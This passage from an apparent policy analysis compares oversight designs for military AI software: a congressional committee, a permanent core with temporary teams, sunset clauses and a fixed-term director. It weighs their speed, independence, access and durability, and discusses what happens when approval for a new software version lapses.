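The committee could not order the Pentagon to wait, because a 1983 Supreme Court ruling ended such vetoes by Congress. It would have to change the law or withhold money, and the June version of the software would probably arrive before it could do either. In wartime, it would mostly learn about decisions after commanders had made them. It would be better at checking whether an overseer still had enough staff, money and access, which change more slowly than the software.

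### How the designs compare

In the table, E marks a judgment that rests mainly on evidence from similar bodies, and R marks one that rests mainly on reasoning.

| Design | Speed | Independence | Access to secrets | Technical skill | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent core with temporary teams | Days for routine updates, weeks for hard ones (R) | Good, if it has its own money and does not run the system (R) | Good for the core; new team members wait for clearances (E) | Good, because it can borrow specialists (E) | The office may last longer than its staff (E) |
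| Sunset clause with mandatory review | Fast until the expiry date, then uncertain (R) | Depends on who does the review (R) | Depends on who does the review (R) | None of its own (R) | Weak for a body that needs renewal; better for a rule that permission must expire (R) |
| Director with a fixed term | Hours for a decision, after a short test (R) | Good only if the director does not build the AI (E) | Good (E) | Good, with long experience (E) | Good at Naval Reactors (E); uncertain if a president objects (R) |
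| Joint congressional committee | Months for a binding decision (E) | Good towards the Pentagon, but it may become a promoter (E) | Good under the atomic committee's rules (E) | Weak without expert staff (R) | About 30 years for the atomic committee (E); a new one already has opponents (E) |

The permanent core handles the March version best, because it can test quickly, call in specialists and approve a model for some conditions but not others. It could also borrow from the other designs. A director with a fixed term could lead it, and a congressional committee could receive its results. Permission for each new version could expire after four months, and if nobody renewed it, the headquarters would return to the last approved version.

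That fallback would avoid a sudden shutdown, but in the wartime case it would bring back the December version, which the enemy's decoys can fool. The overseer would therefore have to compare the risks of each version rather than assume the older one is safe. The commander would know more about the decoys, and the overseer more about the fuel trucks. A law could give the overseer the first decision and let the secretary overrule it for 30 days, with both sets of reasons going to Congress.
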